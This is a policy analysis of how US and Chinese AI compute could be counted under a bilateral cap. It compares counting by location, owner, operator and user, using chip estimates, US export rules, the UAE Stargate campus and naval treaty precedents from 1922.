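Richardson and colleagues combine their result with Synergy's to produce what they acknowledge is a rough estimate of how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They add the 54% in the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%, or 80% with the figure for AI projects. This is close to a count by operator, though it treats everything in the United States as American-run. It also applies a share of investment, some of it only planned, to a measure of existing hyperscale capacity.

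### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so counting by ownership would attribute almost none of it to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
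| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest after the one for SpaceXAI because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and gets 1.64 million, almost the same as the power-based estimate. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies split their chips between AI labs, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

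The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 31% of the total sold. This is a lower bound on American use because it leaves out Meta's recommendation systems, Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work, and every American business that rents a few hundred chips.

Epoch AI also had to decide whether to count chips as a developer's when a cloud company uses them to run that developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. It included this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. The choice could shift either developer's estimate by 10% to 25%. It doesn't affect a national total when the cloud company and the developer are both American. If an Emirati cloud company ran an American model for Emirati customers, the same choice would determine which country's total included the chips.

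### China's own chips

Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 million for China consists of Nvidia and AMD chips sold legally to Chinese customers and all of Huawei's AI chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also counts chips from Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller Chinese designers. Its total is nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, with 460,000 from legal imports and 904,000 from domestic production.

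Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. A cap that measured only operations per second would let China keep a lot of useful inference capacity while using little of its allowance.

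Smuggling adds a large and uncertain amount. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000. The rest depends mainly on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected, which ranges from 10% to 80% in the model. A newer figure is somewhat higher. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the chip research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at 864 per megawatt, Epoch AI's estimate for a large Texas data center.

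China's industry ministry puts national AI capacity at 1,882 exaflops (1,882 quintillion operations per second), according to Particle.news' *China Claims 1,882 Exaflops of AI Compute, Far Above Public Tallies*. That equals about 1.9 million H100s if the ministry is counting 16-bit operations, or about 950,000 if it is counting 8-bit operations. Official purchases plus Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling come to 1.8 million H100 equivalents, so the ministry's figure is at least compatible with the outside estimates. Negotiators would have to settle which precision the figure refers to before they could use it.

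### Chinese developers' compute abroad

Chinese companies also train models in other countries, on American chips that they could not legally import. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, equal to about 34,000 H100s. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech has used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, names the Singapore company Megaspeed as another supplier of compute from the region, including from Malaysia.

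Chinese companies also own some chips abroad, though there is no good estimate of how many. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips without a license, "very likely at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026).

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the compute that Chinese companies rent. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure is all the compute on the commercial rental market. To estimate it, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the compute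 that American AI labs occupy leaves 11 million, and sorting through Epoch AI's "Other" category reduces that to 9 million. This is a very loose ceiling, because Chinese companies could be using all of it only if nobody else outside the top American labs were renting any. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a plausible size to each known cluster, then multiplied the total by a guessed factor to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance. Its chips count as Malaysian by location, Chinese by user and, if Oracle owns them, American by owner.

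Only the cloud companies have better numbers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026. All the estimates predate the November 2026 US rule on remote access. Since then, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so the rented total may already be shrinking.

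A second ChinaTalk article tries to check China's total against demand for compute. It estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and training runs need 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that only 20% of the available compute is in use at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That almost exactly matches the other article's sum of owned, smuggled and rented compute. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million.

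### The Gulf allowance and campus in H100-equivalents

The draft UAE agreement of 2025 would have allowed 500,000 advanced chips a year, and the full 5-gigawatt campus could hold an estimated 2.5 million B200s. The US government has since dropped numerical limits for approved companies, so the allowance is useful mainly as a guide to scale.

1. One B200 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI uses 2.53 for the GB200, a version of the chip that runs slightly faster.)
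2. A year's allowance is 500,000 × 2.3, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents. The American companies' four-fifths would be 920,000 and G42's fifth 230,000.
3. The full campus is 2.5 million × 2.3, or 5.75 million H100-equivalents. If the same split held, American companies would own 4.6 million.
4. Power gives a separate check. Epoch AI's 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, from OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would put the campus at 4.3 million. That ratio covers computing equipment only. If the 5 gigawatts also have to run the cooling and other systems, the total falls to between 2.5 million and 3.9 million, using Epoch AI's range for such overheads.
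5. Newer chips push the other way. Epoch AI expects 2.02 million H100-equivalents from the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, and five times that is about 10 million.

The campus could therefore hold between 2.5 million and 10 million H100-equivalents, depending mostly on which chips it uses and what the 5 gigawatts include. The middle figure of 5.75 million assumes chips that will be outdated by the time the last buildings open.

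### Both countries' totals under each rule

The table puts the datasets together for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. China's figures include smuggled chips.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Largest guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 11–15 | 1.8 (1.4–3.0) | The US share of the world's AI chips |
| By owner | 15.7–18.2 | 1.8 (1.4–3.0) | How much of "Other" is American |
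| By operator | 15–18 | 1.9 (1.5–3.1) | Who runs the projects with no known operator |
| By user | 6–17 | 2.8 (2.0–4.8) | Who rents from the large clouds |

Counted by owner, the American total ranges from 15.7 million, which Epoch AI's estimates support, to 18.2 million. The upper figure is certainly too high, because it assumes that American companies own every unassigned chip that wasn't smuggled to China. Counted by operator, the lower figure is Richardson and colleagues' 76% of the world total. The upper figure uses Pilz and colleagues' 75% instead of Synergy's 54%, and also uses the American share of foreign AI projects. Counted by user, the total ranges from the five developers' 6.1 million to everything that Chinese companies don't use, which assumes that only the US and China use AI chips.

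For China, the central figure by owner or location adds Epoch AI's official and smuggled estimates. The upper end uses ChinaTalk's larger count of Chinese-made chips and the top of the smuggling range. Chips that Chinese subsidiaries own abroad would raise the total by owner by an unknown amount. The total by user adds ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute. Using King's ceiling instead would put the upper end at 12 million, but that is only an arithmetic maximum. Some double counting is also likely, because Megaspeed, which rents compute to Chinese companies, also appears in Epoch AI's list of suspected smuggling cases.

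The choice of counting rule matters more to China's total than the Gulf did to the American total in 2025. Counting by user instead of by owner raises China's total by more than half, from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE came to 26,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.2% of what American companies owned. The American lead is about 9 to 1 by owner, between 6 and 9 to 1 by location, and at most about 6 to 1 by user.

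These differences could decide whether China would comply with a ratio. Under the House committee's proposed limit of 10%, counting by owner would have given China an allowance of about 1.6 million. Its official purchases of 1.1 million would have been within that allowance, but adding smuggled chips would have put it over. Counting American compute by location could have cut the allowance to 1.1 million.

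### How large the Gulf would be beside each country's total

Comparing a future campus with 2025 totals exaggerates its relative size, because both countries will have more chips when it opens. Epoch AI suggests that spending plans imply world compute will double or triple each year. If the US-owned total grows at that rate for two years, it will reach 63 million to 141 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about when Stargate UAE should be complete.

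China's growth is harder to project. King puts China's chip ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of America's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. If China owns 5% as much as America at the end of 2027, its total will be between 3.1 million and 7.1 million. This estimate leaves out smuggling and assumes the US won't greatly relax its export controls, though a deal might include that.

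| Gulf compute | H100-equivalents | As a share of the US total, 2025 | As a share of China's total, 2025 | As a share of the US total, 2027 | As a share of China's total, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 0.25 million | 1.6% | 14% | 0.2–0.4% | 4–8% |
| One year of the draft allowance | 1.15 million | 7% | 65% | 0.8–1.8% | 16–37% |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 2.02 million | 13% | 115% | 1.4–3.2% | 29–64% |
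| Full 5-gigawatt campus | 5.75 million | 37% | 330% | 4–9% | 80–180% |

At full size, Stargate UAE would add only 1% to 3% to the compute American companies own, but it would equal between a quarter and two-thirds of all the compute China owns. The whole campus could match or exceed China's total. If China's holdings were 10% of America's rather than 5%, the figures in China's 2027 columns would halve, but the campus would still equal at least two-fifths of China's total.

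Much of this contrast comes from the difference in the two countries' total compute. When one country has 10 or 20 times as much compute as another, any large data center is small relative to the first country's total and huge relative to the second's. A site in Ohio would produce the same percentages as one in the Gulf, but a cap might not count the Gulf site.

In these projections, the Gulf's share of the American total shrinks only because the number of chips in the US keeps growing, and a cap would limit that growth. If a cap had frozen domestic compute at its 2025 level and exempted data centers abroad, the full campus would have let American companies exceed the frozen total by more than a third. With a freeze at the end of 2027, the excess would be 4% to 9%, or up to 16% with the newer chips that Epoch AI expects. Each later campus abroad would add to the excess.

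## Existing rules and draft agreements: whose compute they count

The US and China have never negotiated a rule for counting compute, but the US Commerce Department has had to write several, because any limit on the quantity of chips requires deciding which chips count. Its export rules mostly treat compute as Chinese if the company that owns or rents it is headquartered in China. To decide what counts as American, they have used ownership, location and headquarters at different times. Most published proposals for limits on both countries either have no rule for assigning compute to a country or have one only for China.

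### Territory and nationality

International law gives a state two main grounds for claiming authority over a data center. The first is territory, which lets the UAE make laws for a building in Abu Dhabi, send inspectors into it and cut off its power. The second is nationality, which lets the United States give orders to American companies wherever they operate. Both grounds apply to an Amazon data center in the UAE, and neither cancels the other.

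Territory is the stronger basis for jurisdiction in practice. A state can legislate about what happens abroad, but it can't enforce its laws on foreign soil without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Washington could order Microsoft to switch off its chips in Abu Dhabi and fine the company in the United States if it refused, but it could not send in American inspectors, let alone Chinese ones, unless the UAE agreed. So the United States could largely keep a promise to limit American-owned compute abroad without the host state's help, but it would need that help to prove compliance.

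A company's nationality is also harder to determine than a person's. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office, so Belgium could not bring a claim for the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company. By that test, a Microsoft subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi is Emirati. A cap that counted compute by owner would therefore have to specify that nationality depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

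The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, requires service providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. This is closest to counting compute by operator, since the requirement depends on who controls the data, regardless of who owns the building.

US export rules also apply based on the technology in a chip. They cover foreign-made chips that derive from American technology, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this provision still applies worldwide. Washington can therefore attach conditions to chips that an Emirati company owns and houses in its own country. It could use that power to demand an inventory from G42, but the inventory would not settle which country's total should include the chips.

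### The AI Diffusion Rule's quota for chips abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a ready-made rule for offshore compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), five days before the Biden administration left office. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers that the bureau trusted.

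The most generous exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed allies, such as Japan, Germany and the UK. No Gulf state was on the list. After an intensive application, such a company could build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization, subject to three limits:

- It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the listed countries.
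- It could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the list.
- If it was headquartered in the United States, it could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

The bureau defined a company's total as the computing power, measured in TPP, that the company, its parents and all its subsidiaries owned. The rule thus used ownership to calculate the total and location to calculate how much of it was abroad.

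Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An approved American company of that size could have put up to 2.5 million abroad, including up to 1.25 million outside the listed countries and up to 350,000 in the UAE. If approved companies had held all 15.7 million H100-equivalents in American hands, they could have put 1.1 million in the UAE. Four-fifths of a full 5-gigawatt campus would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents. To own that many there, the companies would have needed about 66 million worldwide, which is near the bottom of the range projected for the end of 2027.

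Chips that an American company merely rented did not count toward its total. OpenAI owns very little compute, so its own quota would have been very small, but it could have rented chips from other companies. If G42 owned the chips at Stargate UAE, they would have counted against G42's limit. A company from outside the listed countries could apply for a different status, with an allowance for each country where it built. That allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027.

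Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, an estimated 253,000 H100-equivalents, would have fit just within the allowance of 270,000 for the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, assuming newer chips, puts the full gigawatt at 2.02 million, more than six times the 2027 allowance of 320,000. For ordinary buyers, each country outside the list had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which could double if its government gave security assurances. A few months later, the Trump administration was discussing an arrangement under which the UAE would import more than 20 times that allocation every year.

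The bureau also stopped counting chips against an allocation once a company lost, resold or moved them elsewhere, or once they failed or were damaged. The Iranian strikes later made damage a real concern. A compute cap could copy the bureau's clause, but inspectors would need to confirm that a damaged chip was beyond repair.

The rule's weakness as a precedent is that no company ever had to calculate its percentages for an inspector. Exporters were to comply from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the new requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the government never enforced them and formally scrapped the rule in November 2026. The rule does show that American officials once counted an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi as part of an American total, and thought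 they could limit them by quantity.

### The H200 rule and "end use in the United States"

In January 2026 the US government counted American compute differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not qualify.

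One condition limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers "for end use in the United States". An American company's chips in the Gulf therefore do not raise the limit.

Suppose American companies have received 1 million H200s and installed 800,000 at home and 200,000 in Abu Dhabi. China may then receive 400,000. If the companies had installed all 1 million at home, China could have received 500,000, so every two chips they place in the Gulf instead of at home reduce China's maximum by one.

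Foreign companies' chips in the United States do enlarge the base, because the condition depends on where customers use the product. If Humain or G42 installed 100,000 H200s in an American data center, China could receive another 50,000. The condition therefore counts chips by location, and counting by owner would give the opposite result in both cases.

The choice supports only limited conclusions, because the 50% limit applies to each product separately and counts units shipped. It therefore sets no ratio between the two countries' total compute. When American buyers switch from the H200 to newer chips, the H200 base stops growing while American compute continues to rise. The other conditions also point to a concern about supply. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American end users, and chips in an Abu Dhabi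 data center don't help show that customers in the United States have enough. But the bureau also gave a broader reason, to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. American developers' chips in the Gulf would be relevant to that comparison, and the formula leaves them out.

The rule treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. The bureau would consider an application from Tencent for H200s in Shenzhen on its merits, but would still presume a denial if a Tencent subsidiary wanted the same chips in Singapore. Although the rule covers physical exports, applicants must also list any remote users who are in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent, along with those from seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

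### Chinese companies' chips outside China

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company takes delivery. The requirement also applies to companies headquartered in the other countries under a US arms embargo and in Macau. Its status became unclear when the Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations and the government then announced that it would not enforce that rule. Some exporters asked whether they still needed licenses to ship to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

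The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, counts a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Beijing company's subsidiary is Chinese by this test even if it is incorporated in Singapore and keeps every chip there. A cap that counted compute by owner would use the same definition of the owner's nationality. The bureau let genuine data center operators continue using chips they already had "until further notice".

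The guidance did not cover rented chips. For most of the cloud era, the US position was that renting out computing power isn't exporting. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia, and Chinese companies may now rent more than half as much computing power this way as they own.

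In November 2026 the government changed course with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent.

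That threshold is low. 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 H100s (at about 15,800 TPP each) or 333 B200s, and a data hall that size would need less than a megawatt. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run.

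When applying the threshold, the government adds together the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 200 H100s in each of four linked halls, the total is 800 and the supplier needs a license, but if the halls are unconnected, each group of 200 is well below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and expects companies to raise aggregation before comments close on January 19, 2027.

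If a cap limits a country's total stock of chips, links between data centers don't matter, because every chip counts anyway. Links would matter if the cap exempted small sites or limited the size of a single cluster. The UAE's reported plan to replace one campus with a network of smaller sites would then raise the question of whether linked sites count as one, and the November rule offers a definition to start from.

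Under the rule, a change of use can also require a license, for example if a data center in Thailand buys chips for Thai customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so it counts only some uses by Chinese companies.

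*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage requiring data centers and exporters to check customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. Operators will therefore have to collect much of the information needed to count compute by user for Chinese customers, but they don't have to collect it for American ones.

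A separate part of the rule covers five countries where the US government sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips there unless the recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. Stan writes that the companies involved must file monthly reports to use this exclusion. Those reports could eventually give the government a good record of American companies' chips in Johor, Malaysia. The government may know less about their chips in Abu Dhabi, where the July 2026 rule removed the need for individual licenses.

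The remote-access control applies even to American-owned data centers. Since Oracle is headquartered in the US, its Johor cluster for ByteDance would be exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia, but Oracle would still need a license for new chips there because the user is Chinese. When the owner and user are from different countries, the government has based the requirement on the user's country.

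But the rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore covers Chinese companies' use of chips in Johor, but appears not to cover their renting of chips that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States.

### Does Washington count by two standards?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | How it identifies Chinese compute | How it identifies American compute |
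|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded | By the company's or its ultimate parent's headquarters | By owner, with limits on how much can be abroad |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | In force | By location for the new sales; by headquarters for companies outside China | By location |
| Guidance on subsidiaries, May 2026 | In force, with the requirement dating from 2023 | By the recipient's or its ultimate parent's headquarters | Does not count it |
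| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | By the user's or its ultimate parent's headquarters | By headquarters, for exclusions in five countries |

These rules could be read as counting Chinese compute by user and headquarters, wherever the chips are, but US compute by location. If that reading is right, Chinese negotiators could ask why ByteDance's chips in Malaysia count as Chinese while OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi do not count as American.

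The evidence for the Chinese half of this claim is good. The government has applied a headquarters test since 2023 to chips that companies buy, and since November 2026 to large amounts that they rent. The American half depends entirely on the H200 rule. Under the Diffusion Rule, the bureau would have counted what an American company owned anywhere in the world. The exclusion in the five countries and the July 2026 list of approved companies for the UAE both depend on American headquarters, just as the restrictions depend on Chinese headquarters. Washington regards Microsoft in Abu Dhabi as American when it decides whom to trust with chips abroad, and leaves out Microsoft's Gulf chips only when it calculates how many H200s China may buy.

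The United States could also reasonably reply that export controls exist to keep a rival from getting a technology, so it makes sense for them to cover the rival's companies wherever they operate. That purpose doesn't require limiting American companies' use of American chips. A mutual cap would instead compare or limit two countries' compute by agreement, and the two countries could define the totals however they liked. A domestic export rule doesn't commit the United States to a particular definition in a treaty.

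The November rule makes sense only if a company can train an advanced model about as well on chips it rents in another country as on chips at home. If so, that applies to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi as much as to ByteDance in Johor. A cap meant to limit what each country's developers can build would therefore be hard to defend if it counted offshore compute for only one side.

American negotiators could still argue that chips abroad are worth less than chips at home, because a host state can seize them and an enemy may find them easier to hit. But this argument applies more strongly to China's offshore compute, since Washington can cut off Chinese companies' rentals in Malaysia by refusing licenses, while Beijing has no comparable power over American data centers in the UAE. The argument might justify giving offshore chips a lower weight, with a larger discount for the Chinese ones, but it doesn't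 justify a weight of zero for American chips alone.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, but it does not use national compute totals. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere in the coalition. Members would move clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. That cluster threshold is about a fiftieth of the one in the remote-access rule.

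If the UAE joined, inspectors would treat Stargate UAE like any other large data center. It would not matter whether G42 or Oracle owned the chips, or that OpenAI used them, because the chips would not count toward any country's total. The UAE, as the host state, would have to declare them. In this respect the draft is territorial, and it avoids the disputes about subsidiaries and leases that counting by owner would create.

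That solution depends on host states joining. Under the draft, members would restrict the supply of chips to states that stay out and could take protective measures against any that pursued forbidden AI development. These measures are better suited to a hostile outsider than to a friendly host like the UAE, which might refuse to sign but would already have a million or more H100-equivalents that American companies were entitled to use. The United States would be putting pressure on a partner over data centers that Washington had encouraged.

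The draft is also of limited value as a model because it mainly aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the balance of compute between its two leading members is secondary. A cap that Beijing accepts in return for looser chip export controls would be largely about that balance. Negotiators could reuse the draft's inspection provisions, but they would have to write their own rule for counting each country's compute.

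### Destroying a share of each side's chips

A blunter idea is for each country to destroy an agreed fraction of its chips. Although both sides would give up the same proportion, they would still have to agree on which chips count toward each country's total.

At the end of 2025, American companies owned an estimated 15.7 million H100-equivalents, of which between 0.7 million and 4.9 million were abroad. If the agreement required a cut of one half but covered only chips on US territory, the companies would destroy between 5.4 million and 7.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 34% to 48% of their compute instead of 50%. The loss would be smaller if more of their compute were abroad.

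China would benefit from the same loophole. Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and rented roughly another 1 million abroad. Destroying half of the chips in China would remove 0.9 million, about a third of what these companies were using. A territorial rule would therefore favor China at least as much as the United States, provided that the November rule does not end the rentals.

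Counting by owner would close most of the American gap, because Washington could order American companies to destroy chips in the Gulf, though it could not order G42 to do so. Counting by user hardly works here, because Oracle would have to destroy its own chips in Johor to meet China's obligation if ByteDance was renting them that month.

The agreement could instead fix the number of chips each side must destroy. Inspectors would only have to witness the destruction, and nobody would need to know either side's total. Without a further limit, the effect would not last long. If the world's compute keeps doubling or tripling each year, a country that halved its stock could replace what it destroyed in about eight to twelve months. If the agreement also banned replacements, the parties would have to decide whether a new data center in Abu Dhabi counts as one.

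### Limiting sales by total compute

Other proposals would regulate chip sales to China based on the country's total compute as well as the quality of each chip. The House committee's 10% limit is the clearest example, and it too needs a definition of each country's total.

The committee's total for China is close to a count by location, because it leaves out compute that Chinese companies own or rent in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. Export officials have moved away from counting by location since 2023. Including rented compute would have put China far above any allowance under a 10% limit at the end of 2025.

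The committee's "US total" would exclude American companies' chips abroad if the Commerce Department carried over the phrase "end use in the United States" from the H200 rule, but would include them under the Diffusion Rule's definition. By choosing the H200 wording, officials could have cut China's allowance at the end of 2025 by up to 31% without changing the 10% figure.

AI Frontiers' plan to cap the quantity of exported chips is less exposed to this problem if the cap is a fixed number. It would still need a rule on whether a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary counts toward the quota, and the May 2026 guidance suggests how American officials would decide.

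Neither plan needs a host state's signature, because Washington would carry it out through its own licenses. That approach could be extended to American chips in the Gulf with an import quota like the one in the reported draft of the US–UAE agreement. If Washington accepted a cap that included offshore compute, it could write such a quota into its bilateral deals and enforce it through export licenses, without making the UAE a party to an agreement with Beijing. It would first have to reverse part of the July 2026 rule, which has no ceiling for approved companies.

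## Treaty cases: how past agreements counted forces abroad and forces held by allies

Since at least 1922, arms control negotiators have had to settle which forces count toward each country's limit, because great powers keep ships, aircraft and tanks abroad and have allies with their own forces. They have counted an empire's navies as one, left American aircraft in Europe out of the totals, banned basing some weapons abroad, and drafted a treaty that would have counted the same tank twice.

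### One navy for the British Empire

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers of five powers. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

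By then the British dominions governed themselves, and Australia had its own navy. Delegates signed separately for Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India, although Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, signed for South Africa. The treaty still gave the whole empire one quota. That made military sense, because Australia had put its fleet under British command in 1914 and would probably do so again.

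The rule applied no matter which of the king's governments owned a ship or had paid for it. Australia's only capital ship, the battlecruiser HMAS *Australia*, was on the empire's scrapping list, and the Australians sank her off Sydney in April 1924. HMS *Malaya*, which the Federated Malay States had paid for, stayed on the list of ships the empire could keep.

The United States gained most from the single quota, since Britain could not reach its limit and then go on building through the dominions. Weapons and Warfare also lists parity with Britain, a 10:6 margin over Japan and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance as American gains. A compute cap that ignored American data centers in the Gulf would leave open a loophole like the one the quota closed. But the UAE is not an American dominion, and Washington doesn't command its government or G42. The precedent therefore supports counting chips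 against the US cap if Washington could order them switched off, which is close to counting by owner, but gives little support for counting every chip in Abu Dhabi.

The treaty's limit on the size of individual ships applied more broadly than its tonnage quotas. It barred any capital ship above 35,000 tons from being "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. A ban can be this broad because it doesn't require adding up each country's ships. If the tonnage quotas had used the same wording, a ship that a British yard built for Japan would have counted toward both countries' totals.

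The powers also promised not to give or sell warships to any foreign navy. They could still build warships for outsiders within the treaty's size limits, but had to tell the other powers when they signed the contract and when they laid the keel. In wartime they could not seize ships they were building for others, as Britain had done with two Ottoman battleships in 1914. A similar ban on transferring AI chips would stop Nvidia from selling any to G42. The notification rule would be much easier to copy, and it would restore some of the information that disappeared when Washington ended individual licences for approved companies in the UAE.

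Privately owned ships stayed outside the quotas, but governments could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. Among the treaties here, this is the closest parallel to the problem of commercial data centers. The negotiators could regulate conversion and leave the ships uncounted because a freighter needs visible work before it can fight as a warship, whereas a data center can switch from serving customers to training a model without any building work.

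### The freeze on Pacific bases

Japan had wanted a tonnage limit of 70% of the American one, but accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific. The United States could not build up Guam or the Philippines, and Japan could not build up Formosa and several island groups. Without stronger bases near Japan, the American fleet would find it hard to use its larger numbers there.

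The freeze did not apply to Hawaii. It covered Hong Kong and British islands east of 110° east, except those belonging to or near Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore, at about 104° east, was outside the freeze, and Britain went on to build a major naval base there.

In 1922 the powers counted ships by owner, wherever they sailed, and used a separate rule about location to make an unequal ratio acceptable to the weaker side. A compute cap could do the same. Beijing might accept a lower total than Washington's if the United States also agreed to stop expanding data centers in certain host countries. The choice of places would matter as much as it did then, because a freeze limited to the Gulf would still allow expansion in Malaysia and India.

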